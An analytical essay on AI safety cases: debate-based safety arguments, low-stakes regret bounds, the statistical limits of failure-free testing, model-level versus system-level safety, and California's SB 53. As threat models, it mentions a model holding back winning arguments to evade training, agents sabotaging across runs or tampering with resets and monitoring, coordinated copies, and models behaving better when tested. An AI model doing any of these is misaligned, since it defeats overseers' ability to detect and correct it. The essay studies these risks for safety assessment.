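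Debate is a training method for work that people can't easily check. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If each side can expose the other's mistakes, honest answers should win. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
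2. At such an equilibrium, the system's outputs are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε, because the developers keep training the system on its current work.
4. A system with an error rate of at most ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

The first claim has a serious gap because a model might deliberately avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second claim fails if human judges make systematic mistakes, or if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

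The fourth claim turns an error rate into a claim about harm. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the judges would miss, so they assume every error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, which is more than the agent can take in one run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 5. The average run contains one bad action, and if errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an agent that takes five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others also has an error rate of 0.1%, and it sabotages 20% of its runs. Buhl and colleagues propose to support this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions, which is one per run for both agents. The step is safe only if the 0.1% limit holds within every run, which is a much stronger guarantee than an average over runs.

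They also leave open what counts as an action. If an action is a single command, a run might contain 10,000 of them, and an error rate of 0.1% would allow ten bad actions per run. If an action is a whole experiment, a run might contain 20, and the same rate would allow one bad action in 50 runs. A developer therefore has to define "action" before ε means anything, and use the same definition for Z.

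The argument also treats each run separately. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating. An agent could include slightly misleading but never false statements in many papers, so that no single paper fails a check.

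### The low-stakes condition

Buhl and colleagues took the idea of a low-stakes setting from Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period is important. Software that sorts a company's incoming mail is a reasonable example. Each misplaced letter wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, and the developers can retrain the software before the lost time adds up to much.

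Christiano's formal version uses four quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives output y at step t and behaves like an aligned system from then on.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of output at any one step can make to Uₜ.
- k is the delay before training catches up, so that a decision at step t + k can benefit from all data up to step t.

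Regret is the total value lost compared with an aligned system. The goal is to keep it within O(ρk√T), which means at most some constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs.

The definition of Uₜ lets one split the regret into separate decisions. If yₜ is the system's output and yₜ* is the aligned system's, then

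regret = Σ (Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)).

Training on each decision as it arises can keep this sum within the limit if the loss function is convex and the training objective measures Uₜ perfectly. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but doesn't prove it. He expects it partly because any difficulty in training would also hold back the aligned system used for comparison.

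Because Uₜ includes all later consequences, a decision can have high stakes even if it does no immediate damage. If one command lets an agent switch off its own monitoring, ρ has to cover whatever follows from that.

A debate-trained system doesn't have a perfect objective, since some errors remain even after successful training. Buhl and colleagues therefore give a bound with a second term:

regret = O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

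The first term is the harm from adapting to new situations, and the second is the harm from errors that training doesn't remove. The table shows both in multiples of ρ, for k = 10, ε′ = 0.1% and constants of 1.

| Decisions | Cost of adapting | Cost of remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
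| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 0.0011 |

The loss per decision does not fall below 0.001ρ however long the system runs, so whether it is acceptable depends on ρ. An error rate of 0.1% over a million decisions means 1,000 errors on average. If no mail-sorting error costs more than $10, those errors cost at most $10,000 on average, far less than the $1 million saved if the software saves a dollar per letter. If a single error could release a pathogen, a guarantee that allows 1,000 errors is worthless. By the union bound, an error rate of one in 100 million, which is 100,000 times lower, would keep the chance of any error to at most 1%.

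A deployment can be harmful even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people couldn't understand the individual steps.

Buhl and colleagues write that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because developers can't wait for a disaster and then train the system not to repeat it. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for the argument if an early, carefully contained system could do the safety research needed for its more dangerous successors.

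They have two main ideas for high-stakes settings. One is to generate many candidate actions and apply debate to them before the system takes any. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. The other is to extend the evidence for the first two claims. For example, a method for finding situations where a model behaves badly could provide training data that better resembles deployment.

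Buhl and colleagues also suggest that human judges may be less likely to miss serious errors than trivial ones, so that the remaining errors do little harm. This is plausible, but the judges would have to miss very few serious errors. Even if only one error in 1,000 were serious, a million decisions at an error rate of 0.1% would include one serious error on average. They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

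### What failure-free testing can support

Safety engineers faced the problem of very low error rates long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss civil aircraft, for which a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a single critical system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

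They also point out that the hour may be the wrong unit. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, engineers use the probability of failure on demand.

To find out what testing can establish, Littlewood and Strigini take an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

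t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has only a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours. If we count decisions instead of hours, a system that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure has only a 0.1% chance of making a million decisions in deployment without one.

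Other evidence can help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a developer argues that its method has produced a safe system every time. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion about the method would assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next system being safe. After five safe systems, that probability is 86%.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument and finds its basic message still valid. It rejects the common reading that the argument set a fixed limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computing had made far longer tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that checks the results can be trusted.

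Doubts of this kind can make further testing useless. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor can justify after a series of successful tests, given only a few stated beliefs. These may include a small probability that test results are positively correlated. In the extreme case, one success makes all the others certain. This could happen if all the test cases are too easy or if the checker can't recognise a particular failure.

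The table applies a simplified version of their worst case. An assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that the system is good, meaning it fails once in 100,000 uses. Otherwise the system is bad and fails just over once in 10,000 uses. The third column adds a 1% probability that the system is bad and the tests can't reveal it. In the fourth column, that probability is still 1%, but a good system never fails.

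| Tests without failure | Tests certainly independent | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, good system never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the third column, confidence rises at first and then collapses. Even a good system would probably fail at least once in 500,000 independent tests, so a faulty test better explains a perfect record that long. In the fourth column, a good system would produce a perfect record. Salako and Zhao consider this possible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving software that relies on machine learning. A language model seems closer to the self-driving software.

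These are worst cases, and an assessor with good evidence that the tests work can be more confident. A few failures can provide such evidence, because they show that the test can detect failures. In Salako and Zhao's model, a long run of successes can then raise confidence towards certainty again. Developers of a language model could plant known bad responses among the test results and see whether the graders find them. That would not help against a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them.

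Even if independence is not in doubt, a good test result supports only a modest claim about a long deployment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest justifiable probability that a system will handle a given number of future uses without a failure. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and then sees 100,000 successful tests. By the paper's formula, the probability that the next 100,000 uses all succeed could be as low as 34%.

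### The model or the system in its setting

A safety case also has to specify what it is about. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes downstream safety from upstream safety. Traditional safety engineers work on downstream safety, which means they assess a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Work on frontier AI has mostly concerned upstream safety, meaning properties of a model that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

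Narayanan and Kapoor think the upstream approach rests on a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it. An email asking customers to confirm their account details is routine if a bank sends it and fraud if a criminal does, and a model given only the request may not have the information to distinguish the two.

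In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Another argument for claims about models is practical. If a thousand companies build products on one model, its developer can test it once for knowledge of nerve agents, and each company can reuse the result. Otherwise, each company would have to repeat a test that few are qualified to run.

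A company that builds on a model can reuse evidence about what the model can't do, but it should measure how often the model misbehaves in its own product. A model that has never learned how to make a nerve agent lacks that knowledge in every product, unless a company trains it further or connects it to a source that has the information. The rate of harmful responses can differ much more between products. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was about eleven times as high through the programming interface as on the consumer site, with identical weights.

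Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object mainly to when AI developers make their safety case, and less to their choice of the model as the unit of analysis. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Frontier AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a release after the model is finished, by showing that they couldn't find a problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash.

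The limits of testing support this criticism. If no feasible test can show a failure rate of one in 100 million, the rest of the argument has to come from how developers built the system and what surrounds it. The debate sketch partly answers the criticism, since it relies mainly on a theory of training and specifies the deployment in detail. But it contains little about the company that would run the datacentre, apart from a suggestion that outsiders regularly check whether staff follow the procedure.

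Looking at the whole system makes it harder to decide where the system ends. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies modify models, combine them with other products and pass them on, and that there is no standard way to list these dependencies or divide responsibility for them. If a hospital buys its chatbot from a firm that adapted another company's model, each of the three may reasonably think one of the others is responsible for checking doses.

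### Limits in regulation and law

Regulators in older industries set limits on harm for a stated amount of use. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

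AI developers more often use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Reaching the threshold shows that a certain harm is possible but not how likely it is, because the likelihood also depends on how many people want to cause the harm and what other obstacles they face.

Some developers instead ask how much risk a new model adds compared with its predecessor or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed while each release looks acceptable. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6.

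California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, measures harm per incident. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version, which the Assembly also analysed, set the threshold at 100 people.

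The incident must also be one of the listed kinds. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises these as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; an autonomous cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

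This definition leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. If an AI agent steals $1,000 from each of two million people, the total is $2 billion, but the law may count it only if a court treats the thefts as one incident. A chatbot that gives wrong doses in hundreds of hospitals falls outside the definition however many patients die, because medical errors aren't on the list. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) similarly notes that the law concentrates on catastrophes rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

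The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less. Unlike the limits for aviation and nuclear power, the definition includes no numerical probability or time period. Two developers could both call a risk immaterial when one means a 1% chance per year and the other a 1% chance over the model's lifetime.

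There are good reasons for a narrow definition. An incident usually has a date, a place and a list of victims, so a regulator can establish that it happened, whereas it took a randomised trial to detect the small, gradual effect of flattery on people's friendships. Lawmakers can also deal with wrong doses through medical regulation and with stolen money through criminal law. But a developer whose safety case covers only the risks in SB 53 would have no reason to include wrong doses or stolen money.
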